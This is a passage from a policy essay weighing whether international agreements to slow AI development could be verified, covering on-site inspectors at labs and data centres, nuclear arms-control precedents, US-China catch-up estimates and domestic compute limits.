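Supporters argue that distrust is a major obstacle and that governments could reduce it with simple methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, where they could access digital records, equipment and employees. It claims that unapproved training runs would then be extremely difficult to hide, just as it is hard for a plane to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The claim is plausible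 for large known sites but much weaker for hidden ones. A government would also have to accept inspectors in some of its most sensitive facilities.

Better verification can also change which agreements a government will consider. If both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race but each expects the other to cheat, reliable evidence of compliance could allow an agreement that was previously too risky.

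Proof of non-training cannot create a common interest where none exists. Cameron (2020) describes the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 SALT agreements as largely a response to anxieties that Washington and Moscow shared. Daley assumes a common interest in avoiding surprise but does not claim to have shown that one exists. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe that it can catch up.

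Some opponents would reject an agreement even with good verification. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, emphasise AI's potential to amplify a state's power. If a government expects to use this power to win, proof that its rival has stopped training does not give it a reason to stop too.

Others doubt that the United States needs an agreement before slowing down. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of a US pause. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China's progress depends partly on American advances. Chinese models trail by about seven months, but without these advances the gap would be 13 or 14 months. If that is right, a moderate US slowdown would also slow China, and a US regulator could begin with domestic checks.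 The argument would not support a pause of several years, because China could eventually catch up without American advances.

A domestic slowdown could also allow time for negotiations. Dean and Larsen hope to gain a year's delay from limits on research compute. They think a year is most likely not enough, and want governments to use it to establish a more lasting policy.

Technical work can begin before governments reach a political agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing concepts that governments later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long schedule. He suggests short rounds of joint testing in which laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists measure what each verification system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. These could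 start as separate national or unofficial exercises.
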